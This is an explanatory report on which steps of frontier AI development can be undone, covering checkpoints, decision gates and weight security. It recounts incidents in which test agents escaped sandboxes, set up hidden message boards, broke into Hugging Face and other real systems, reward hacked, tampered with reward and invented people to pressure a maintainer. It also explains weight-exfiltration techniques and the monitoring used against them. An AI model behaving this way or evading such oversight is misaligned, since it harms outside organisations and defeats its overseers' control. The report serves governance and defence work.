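# Which internal steps in frontier AI development cannot practically be undone

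## How a frontier model is made, and when a step cannot be undone

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A company spends months building one, and for most of that period nobody outside the company can use it. Discussion of safety has tended to focus on the final step, when customers get access. In January 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, objected to that focus in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It argued that a company that only stores a powerful model, or uses it in-house, already exposes other people to risk, because thieves may copy the model, staff may misuse it, and the model may act in ways nobody intended.

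If harm can start that early, it matters which of the early steps a company could take back on discovering a mistake.

### From raw data to release

Staff and contractors first collect text, code and images, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. The company then runs the model through billions or trillions of examples in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training changes the weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

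During training, the company saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment that training can resume from. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls them snapshots. It also keeps variants, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which testers use to see what the underlying model can do. A single project therefore produces several related models, some of them less safe than the one customers use.

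Later training refines the result. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the company adjusts it towards what scores well. The score may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as running the model's code to see whether it works. In some tasks the model works as an agent, meaning it acts through tools, for example by running code or using a network. The usual precaution is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain whatever the model does.

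Developers test the model throughout this process. Capability tests measure what it can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computer systems. Alignment tests examine what it tends to do and whether it stays within what its developers and users intended. Running a test can itself have consequences. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 disclosed that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

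Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it. It comes before release, and sometimes no release follows. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected that the most advanced systems would appear first inside the companies that developed them, and that a growing number would never be released. Internal use can begin well before release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company began using it internally on 24 February. Anthropic published the card six weeks later, and even then offered the model only to selected partners.

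Staff can use a new model to help build the next one. A later model is a successor if an earlier model helped produce its data, training code, grading or design. Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among the training material for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A related technique, distillation, trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

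Besides the weights, the company gains algorithmic insight, which is know-how about building or training a model. It may publish that know-how, or an employee may take it to a competitor. Someone could also exfiltrate the weights or the know-how, which means copying them out of the company's systems without authorisation.

A company can release a model in two main ways. The first is to host it on computers the company controls and let customers send requests, which allows the company to shut off access and restore it later. Anthropic has done this, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* page carries a notice that access to an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, is back. A company can also change the safeguards around a hosted model without changing the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have the same weights but different filters. The second way is to publish the weights for anyone to download.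 No company can recall them afterwards, so publishing weights is the clearest irreversible step in the field and a useful comparison for earlier steps.

In practice, these stages overlap and repeat. Companies publish a good deal about the tests they run before release, but much less about how they use models internally.

### What it means to undo a step

In a strict sense, every action is irreversible. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the example of a man who plays tennis instead of working and can never get the afternoon back. Sunstein therefore suggests asking how much it would cost to restore the earlier state. That cost varies along a continuum, with no natural line between reversible and irreversible.

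MichaelA (2023), a pseudonymous forum author, adds in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* that an effect can disappear because someone reverses it or because it washes out, which includes cases where the same thing would have happened anyway. If a company leaks a training trick that three competitors were about to discover, the leak is permanent but its effect lasts only a few months. Copied weights are different, at least at first, because they do not decay, though the model will look less powerful as others catch up.

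A step in AI development is practically irreversible when the company cannot undo it quickly and cheaply enough to prevent most of the harm. The answers to four questions determine whether a step meets this definition.

- Can the company find every copy or effect? It can list the servers on which it stored a model. It may have no idea who else has a copy, or which later models learned from the outputs.
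- Can it remove what it finds? Deleting a file on its own machines is easy. A method that other researchers have read and understood stays with them.
- Can it do so before most of the harm occurs? An agent with network access can do in minutes what takes staff days to notice.
- Would it bear the cost under competition? A company might have to throw away months of training while its rivals carry on.

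A step is reversible if all four answers are yes and the repair is cheap. It is reversible at a high cost if all four answers are yes but the company would have to, say, discard a training run or release a product a few months late. It is practically irreversible if any answer is no.

The question about competition concerns whether a company would undo a step, while the others concern whether it could. A government could overrule a company that chooses to keep a dangerous model, but it could not recover copies that nobody can locate. The company's willingness still matters, because anyone deciding whether to allow a step needs to know what the company will do if things go wrong. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the leading company can use its models to automate research and extend its lead. Under those conditions, a company's promise to discard its best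 model is not very reliable.

The claim in METR's essay that training is "much less reversible" than internal use or public access is a good test of the definition. Ceasing to use a model ends the risks that came from using it, whereas a company that stops training still has the weights, which someone may steal if security is weak. That is right, but the company could also delete the weights, which ends the risk if no copy has got out. The obstacle is then the price of the training run. A step's grade therefore depends on what has happened since and on who is willing to pay.

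Whether a step can be undone doesn't determine how bad it is. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is irreversible but calls for no special principle. Permanently deleting a redundant checkpoint is also irreversible, and it is harmless. An update that makes a hosted model give customers bad medical advice is harmful, but the company can withdraw it the same day. Withdrawing it does not undo the harm to a patient who has already followed the advice.

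How much a step costs is a separate question from whether it can be undone. Economists often call a decision irreversible when its cost is sunk, and *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on when firms should adopt AI, uses the word that way. By that standard every pretraining run is irreversible, because the money spent on electricity can't be recovered. Sunk costs affect safety indirectly, by making the company reluctant to discard the model it paid for.

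### Why waiting is worth more when a step is irreversible

The classic argument comes from a paper in environmental economics, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), in which Arrow and Fisher consider projects whose environmental costs are uncertain. Their example is a redwood forest that the authorities could keep for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. If the authorities keep the forest this year, they can still log it next year, but once they log it they cannot restore it on any useful timescale. If they expect to know more next year about what the forest is worth, logging now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Arrow and Fisher write, in a sentence Sunstein quotes, that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision "should be adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails".

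Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restated this with two periods. Suppose the decision-maker holds back in the first. Let A be the value, in the second period, of still holding back, and B the value of going ahead then; both are uncertain today. Someone who will learn nothing in the meantime must choose on averages and gets the larger of the two, max(E[A], E[B]), where E stands for the average over all possibilities weighted by their chances. Someone who will learn the truth can pick the better course in each case, and on average gets E[max(A, B)]. The option value is the difference:

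OV = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

The value of being able to wait for more information before choosing is never negative, because fitting the choice to what is learned cannot do worse than making one choice in advance. A decision-maker who has already taken an irreversible step gets none of this value, whatever they learn later. This holds even if the decision-maker is not averse to risk.

Fisher and Hanemann calculated the option value for a partly hypothetical case, a tract of land in Mexico with a wild relative of corn that might one day yield a better crop. They put the expected future benefits of developing the land at $3.111 billion and those of preserving it at $0.763 billion. The option value was still $0.328 billion, so development should wait unless its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

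The argument for delay holds only if there is a real prospect of learning more. OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* notes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

In this hypothetical example with invented numbers, a company is considering a step that yields 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. There is a 2% chance that the step is harmful, in which case it also causes a loss of 1,000 units. A test lasting one period detects 80% of harmful cases and raises no false alarms. The step can therefore be harmless (98%), harmful and detected (1.6%), or harmful and missed (0.4%).

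| Case | Chance | Irreversible, go now | Irreversible, test first | Stoppable, go now and test meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 98% | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Harmful, caught | 1.6% | 20 − 1,000 = −980 | 0 | 10 − 50 = −40 |
| Harmful, missed | 0.4% | 20 − 1,000 = −980 | 10 − 1,000 = −990 | 20 − 1,000 = −980 |
| Expected value | | 19.6 − 15.68 − 3.92 = 0 | 9.8 + 0 − 3.96 = 5.84 | 19.6 − 0.64 − 3.92 = 15.04 |

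Taking an irreversible step immediately is worth the same as never taking it. Testing first gives up 10 units of early benefit but still comes out 5.84 units ahead. That entire gain is option value, because a company that waited a period without testing would face 10 − 20 = −10 and would do better not to take the step.

In the last column, the company can stop after one period at a loss of 50. The odds and the test are the same, but the company should now start immediately and test as it goes, because waiting would leave it 9.2 units worse off.

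Going now remains better than testing first until the loss on stopping reaches 625, so a step that can be reversed only at a large loss may still be worth taking before the results are in. Doubt about whether the stop will work matters more. If the stop fails, the company is back in the irreversible case, which is worth 0, so it needs to be about 39% confident that the stop will work before going now beats testing first. Even an irreversible step can be worth taking without testing first. If the chance of harm is 1% instead of 2%, going ahead at once is worth 10 and testing first is worth 7.92.

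The example leaves out a great deal, and in practice nobody knows the 2% or the 80%. It also assumes, as Fisher and Hanemann do, that learning does not depend on going ahead, an assumption they flag as very important. This is reasonable for a forest but often fails for a model, because a company cannot test a model it has not trained, and some faults show up only in real work. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* treats a pilot as the solution. The company spends a limited sum to learn something that waiting would not teach, and keeps the larger decision open. That works for AI development only if the company can stop the pilot.

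Delay may also forfeit more than one period's benefit. MichaelA points out that postponing an action sometimes means losing the chance to take it. As Sunstein argues about climate policy, both acting and waiting may cause irreversible losses. If a less careful competitor takes the lead during the test, the careful company may never regain it.

The most important omission is probably who bears the loss. The company gets the 10 units, but much of the 1,000-unit loss would fall on other people. If the company bears only a tenth of the loss, taking the irreversible step now is worth 20 − 2 = 18 to it, while testing first is worth 9.44. The company will therefore take the step now, since that is the better choice by its own accounts.

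### The parts of a decision gate

That difference is a reason for a company to decide in advance when work must stop for review. A decision gate is a point at which work may not proceed until someone has reviewed specified evidence and approved the next step. It has four parts. The trigger is the event that activates the gate, such as a planned training run or a test score. The evidence is what the reviewers must have. The decider is the person or body with authority to refuse. The consequence is what happens if the decider refuses or the evidence is missing, and without one the review cannot stop the work.

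Engineers in other fields use similar reviews. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example for an illustrative robot maker, using a form with entries for the decision, the decision-maker, the purpose, the consequence of error and whether the decision is reversible. In the example, the head of product development must decide whether to keep paying for safety controls, and a decision to halt that work is listed as reversible. The form is a modest tool, but someone has to record whether a step is reversible before it is taken.

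At AI companies, many triggers come from a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on severe risks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A framework typically sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. For example, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it did not reach the next threshold, which is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

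*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that far less is known about how developers decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on release, and cites the suggestion by Stix and colleagues that internal governance of such decisions may be largely absent. Claude Mythos Preview is one documented case. Early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable, and Anthropic, for the first time, held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use. The planned internal use prompted the review, and Anthropic itself used the results to decide whether to give staff access and let the model interact with internal infrastructure, which the company worried the model might damage. The weights already existed by then, so the review could keep the model away from those systems but could not prevent the risk of theft that began with training.

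## Training and testing a model: what can be rolled back and what cannot

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training and returned to a checkpoint from before a problem appeared. A company can undo most of what it does to a model during training this way, but not what the model does to other people's computers in the meantime. Three organisations reported such incidents in the summer of 2026.

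### What a checkpoint restores

Loading a checkpoint restores the model's weights to what they were when the checkpoint was saved, which removes the effects of any later training. It doesn't recover the time that has passed since then or the money spent on computing. It also doesn't undo anything an agent did outside the run, such as sending a message or copying a password.

How much training a company loses by rolling back a model depends mostly on how long the problem went unnoticed. Suppose a bad habit starts on day *s*, staff notice it on day *d*, and the company saves a checkpoint every *k* days. The last clean checkpoint was saved at most *k* days before the habit started, so the company loses between *d* − *s* and *d* − *s* + *k* days of training.

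Rolling back Mythos Preview set its training back three days. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model had begun addressing remarks to a reviewer in its answers and code comments, even when the task involved no reviewer. It had carried the habit over from training tasks that did mention one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward intended to encourage honesty. Both habits are signs of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint that predated the habits and changed the environments, which are the tasks, tools and scoring rules used in reinforcement learning. Without that change, the restored model would probably have learned the same habits again.

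The rollback was easy because the signs were in plain text and staff saw them early. Nobody outside the company had to repair anything. But Anthropic did not detect the tendency to reward hack in an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training.

By spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It had also discovered that in a fraction of its runs it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. This would be the harder of the two mistakes to roll back, because staff read the chain of thought to find out whether anything has gone wrong.

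In April, Anthropic therefore froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that ran them. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacks to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after they were fixed. Some flawed environments still got through afterwards, sometimes because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

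To see what such flaws can do to a model, Anthropic also deliberately trained one of its large Opus-class models on 80 real environments that a model could cheat. In later tests the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model did nothing comparable before this training, which suggests that an early enough checkpoint is free of the problem. The attacks harmed nobody because a second model simulated the result of every action, whereas at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, the actions were real.

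### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so no release decision could have prevented the incident. The date comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

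- 12 May: During a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in a shared internal service, asking other agents for it. OpenAI had intended these agents to work separately. Others found the notes and added their own, and the service became a message board.
- 26 May: Agents used the service to reach the internet, which OpenAI had not intended. Around this time an internal team saw some of the activity, but its significance never reached the people who led the response in July.
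- 27 June: A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- 4–6 July: The agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement, which also wiped the message board.
- 7 July: OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.
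- 8 July: Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board.
- 11–13 July: Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, without knowing whose model was responsible.
- 19 July: An alert at OpenAI led staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected its own agents to the Hugging Face intrusion.
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed its involvement.

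The decision to stop came 54 days after the first unintended internet access. During the intrusion, agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, over a weekend.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the July message board and about 700 joined the attack. The researchers, from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that the agents mainly wanted clues about how to fool the test's automatic scorer. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not contain the check that the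 agents were trying to get past.

OpenAI could reverse much of this on its own machines. It stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and started rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July it had locked down the research model's weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of that model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found one more checkpoint from the same family and shut that down too. Even inside the company, it took ten days from the 19 July alert to find every copy that OpenAI has reported.

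Hugging Face could reverse only some of the effects. The agents had run code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also copied some private data into public datasets. Hugging Face could replace its credentials and had already begun to, but it could not undo the exposure of private data, and it is hard to account for every copy of data that has been public. OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. By the test set out earlier, the intrusion was practically irreversible for OpenAI because the harm occurred before detection and on systems OpenAI did not control.

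OpenAI had reported a separate escape a day earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. The company said it had paused another pre-release model, which had left its sandbox and posted to the code-hosting site GitHub.

### Why wiping the shared system was not enough

When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service in early July, it deleted the agents' messages. Two days after the new service came online, agents running on the research model had started a new board. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when the old board and the internet access were available.

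Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent to look for notes left by other agents. Suppose an agent finds such a note, uses the answer in it and gets a high score. Training then makes the steps that led to the score slightly more likely, including looking for notes. This change is in the weights, so deleting the note from the server does not undo it.

OpenAI found evidence of this in its training records. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original obtained the original, copied it and received a positive reward. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed their surroundings more and more often. Unauthorised communication overall stayed roughly level, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Willison (2026), in *My comment on Now we have a timeline*, had already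 suspected in early August that training was central to what went wrong.

The second board could have other explanations. The resumed test still contained the apparently impossible tasks, and a persistent agent might have hit on the idea without having learned it. The setting also mattered, since the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI later ran the test with the instructions and software that surround its commercial products. OpenAI says only that training probably made the idea of a message board more evident to the agents. The evidence about training comes from OpenAI alone, because Wijk and colleagues did not examine that period. Still, the serious behaviour was rising during training, before the July test began, so it is difficult to attribute that rise to the test.

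If training was the cause, a full reversal in July required a clean service and an older checkpoint, though how much older is uncertain. If the habit went back to the first note of 12 May, OpenAI would have had to discard about eight weeks of training, compared with Anthropic's three days. OpenAI eventually abandoned the whole model instead, which was presumably easier to accept for a research prototype than for the next product.

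Restoring an old checkpoint would not have been enough either. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model, which had its own later training, found material that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access.

### The incidents with Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, had left the connection open, so Claude reached the internet without breaking out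 of the environment.

In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. A research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

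The models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself they were not. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic found this pattern cautiously encouraging but warned that three isolated cases are not an experiment.

The next report came within a week, on 4 August. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to measure what the models could do. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several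 people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of its first alert and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind. It found no resulting real-world harm, though it conceded that several cases came close to causing it.

| | How agents reached the internet | Time to detection | Most serious outside effect |
|---|---|---|---|
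| OpenAI | By breaking out through a shared service | 8 days after the Hugging Face intrusion began | Access to a company's production systems, credentials and private code |
| Anthropic | Through a connection left open by mistake | About 7 months in the slowest case | Access to live data; malicious package run on 15 systems |
| AISI | With permission | About 3 days | Failed attempt to plant malicious code |

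The seven-month figure comes from a follow-up review. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR's planned independent review. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the January incident involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, so the model could already break into a real system while still in development.

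These events occurred in about one run in 23,500 in Anthropic's records and about one in 12 in AISI's. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because AISI's agents all had internet access and a very hard task, whereas many of Anthropic's runs may never have been online. The gap is probably weak evidence about the models, since Mythos 5 appears in both sets.

### When tool use needs a gate

Pretraining does not need a gate on grounds of irreversibility, because the model learns to predict text and carries out no actions. Developers can undo everything except the money spent by restoring an earlier checkpoint. This changes once a computer starts executing the model's commands, which in practice happens during reinforcement learning or when staff first test a checkpoint with tools.

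A gate on every such run would be excessive, because developers run these tasks in enormous numbers and a weak model in a sealed sandbox can do very little. The danger arises when a model is good enough at finding weaknesses and its machine has some route to other systems, which need not be an internet connection. AISI now says that internet access must be "actively justified rather than a default". That is a sensible response to its own incident, but the rule alone would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which got out through a service that supplied software.

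The gate should therefore come before the first training run or test in which a capable model can execute code on a machine that shares any service, credential or network with other systems. The final round of testing before release is too late. OpenAI's agents reached the internet during training in May, and the Opus 4.6 checkpoint broke into a real system in January.

Nobody knows how capable a model is until they have tested it with tools. One way around this is to run a pilot before the real test, as Anthropic now asks its outside testers to do. In the pilot, the model tries to escape from its sandbox without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Staff can stop the pilot, but they would have to repeat it on later checkpoints because a model improves as it trains.

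The reviewers at the gate would need evidence that the sandbox is sealed, that the tasks are solvable, and that someone with the authority to end the run is watching it. That authority matters because an early warning makes a step reversible only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, and since August it has required such monitoring for tool-using training and tests of its most capable models. But the run continued even after an alert on 27 June.

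Restarting after a failure should trigger the same review. By the time OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, it had repaired the service, but the research model had spent weeks training alongside it before the repair. Reviewers that day would have had to examine the repairs and the model's training history, then decide which checkpoint, if any, was safe to run.

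## Copies of the weights outside the company

Checkpoints make training reversible, but each one is also a file that somebody could copy. OpenAI needed ten days to find the copies of its research model on its own machines, and it could not have deleted a copy on somebody else's.

A thief who copies the weights leaves the original file in place, so the company may not notice. The thief can make more copies and keep them on disks that are never connected to a network. The company can't switch off the stolen model, because it runs on any suitable computer without a connection to the company.

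A thief who copies the weights also leaves most of the safeguards behind. The filters that check requests and answers are separate programs on the company's servers. A thief who took the weights of Fable 5.1 would also have Mythos 5.1, which differs only in its filters. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is in the weights, but a thief can remove it with a little further training. RAND, a US research organisation, concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that, besides the weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network, and enough computing power to run the model. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

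A theft therefore fails the first of the four tests of reversibility, since the company cannot find every copy.

### Exposure begins with the first useful checkpoint

Theft becomes a risk once a checkpoint can do something a thief would want, which may be months before release. A checkpoint from the first days of pretraining is of little use to anyone. The risk applies equally to models the company never releases. Anthropic said in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that it routinely trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions" it does not plan to release.

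Some of these internal versions are more dangerous than the product. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary on security at AI companies, lists helpful-only models, models deliberately trained to misbehave, and models with extra hacking ability for use by vetted defenders. It warns that some internal versions may never be fully evaluated, in which case the company would not know what a thief had gained.

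Every person and system able to read the weights increases the risk that they will be stolen or leaked. RAND considered five settings where a company must protect them: training, research, internal use, the hosted service, and installations that another organisation runs for itself. Someone could steal the weights from one poorly protected backup even if every other copy were well secured.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND avoids the dispute by proposing software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them. This should work for most jobs, because staff seldom need to read the weights directly to run or test a model.

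### RAND's attackers and security levels

Companies and governments took their vocabulary for this problem from RAND's report, which drew on interviews with about 30 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. It identifies 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, and sorts them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- using stolen or guessed credentials
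- exploiting flaws in the access-control system
- going round the main defences, for example through a forgotten copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as training an imitation on the model's outputs
- reaching isolated networks or eavesdropping on equipment
- physical intrusion
- compromising suppliers
- recruiting, bribing or threatening people

Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 attack methods on real systems. Strong protection against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, because a company with excellent software security can still employ someone who takes a bribe. Eight of the methods are probably feasible for states but not for criminals or amateurs, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against these eight.

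RAND also divides attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, describes a system that could probably withstand attacks from the corresponding class.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers; tracking of copies across the network |
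| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage; software that resists copying; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output; protection of weights while in use; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; eight layers |

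The top two levels differ in how much effort the attacker puts in, so the same country could be behind an attack at either level. RAND assumes that a leading state can mount more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful with top priority.

The levels are expert estimates that nobody has tested by having a state try to break in. RAND's specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND's lead author, Nevo, warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources, so defences that met SL3 in 2024 may not meet it now.

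*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. This is one commentator's judgement, and outsiders have little to check it against. Anthropic, for instance, removes details from its public security plans, partly to avoid helping attackers. The commentary credits Anthropic with two steps towards SL4. The company lets only approved programs run, and it limits outbound bandwidth, though it uses network controls rather than the hardware SL4 calls for.

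Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is consistent with that estimate. It says the goal of the company's current protections is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at stealing weights, and that the company cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. If SL3 is about right, the companies can probably keep out criminals and disgruntled employees but not a determined state.

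### How limits on outbound traffic buy time

Weights are unusually large for something so valuable, and this helps the defender. Consider a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, stored at one byte each. The file is 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to send it out is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

T = 8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ speed in bits per second

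Copying 1 terabyte of weights takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second. A security team that notices after one day is too late at the faster speed, but at the slower speed it can cut the connection with about 11% of the file copied, and part of a model is worth far less than the whole.

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) calculate a thief's chance of finishing undetected as (1 − *p*)^T, where *T* is the number of days the theft takes and *p* is the defender's probability of detecting it on each day, assumed to be constant. The table applies this formula to the hypothetical model, with an invented daily detection rate of 10%.

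| Outbound limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Chance of finishing undetected | Time if compressed eightfold | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 99% | 17 minutes | over 99% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 38% | 28 hours | 89% |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.006% | 11.6 days | 30% |

The top row probably overstates the thief's chances, because a sudden large transfer is easier to notice than a slow one. The other rows show how much a tighter limit helps and how much compression reduces that benefit.

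A thief can accept a damaged copy of a model and repair it later with more training. Earlier estimates had assumed that the thief would want a copy that runs well immediately, so Brown and colleagues investigated compression. They estimated that attackers willing to make repairs could shrink a model by 16 to 100 times, cutting the time needed to steal it from months to days. They started from weights stored at two bytes per parameter, so 16 times is equivalent to about 8 times for the one-byte model in the table. They tested the full process, including the repair, only on small models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models seemed easier to compress, but it is unknown whether a frontier model would recover as well.

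Extra time helps only if defenders stop the transfer before it finishes. At 10 megabits per second, the hypothetical model could be sent out almost six times in the 54 days that OpenAI took to stop its agents. A defender who took seven months, as in the slowest Anthropic case, would lose the model even at 1 megabit per second.

### How tight the limits can be

RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The answer must depend partly on who uses the model. A company whose only users are its own staff can keep nearly all traffic inside its buildings, but a public service has to send answers to customers all day.

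An intruder who controls the servers of such a service could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose detecting this by recomputing the answers on a second, isolated server with the same weights. A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, but the computer derives the randomness from a starting number called a seed, so the second server can use the same seed to repeat the calculation. Hiding data in an answer changes some of its tokens, so it no longer matches the recomputed one.

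The match is never perfect, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different runs. The checker has to tolerate small differences, and an intruder can hide a little data in them. For a model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues cut the share of traffic an intruder could use to less than 0.5%. They calculate that stealing a 1-terabyte model through a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. If the thief could first compress the model eightfold, 200 days would fall to 25.

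Very slow leaks are harder to catch. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a version of the check that can run after every response without false alarms accumulating. In its experiments, some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 responses. That rate would hamper the theft of a terabyte, but an encryption key is only a few hundred bits long and could leak in a few long responses.

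None of this stops a person from carrying a disk out of the building, a case that Brown and colleagues deliberately leave out. Protecting against that requires guards, searches and a rule that nobody handles the weights alone.

### Anthropic's hardening in 2026

Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in early April 2026 because it had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the company's own agents had become too numerous for its usual access controls and monitoring.

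It reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Standing access is permission that is always active, so an intruder who takes over an account with it can reach those systems immediately. Automated accounts matter as much as human ones because an agent that goes wrong can use whatever permissions it has.

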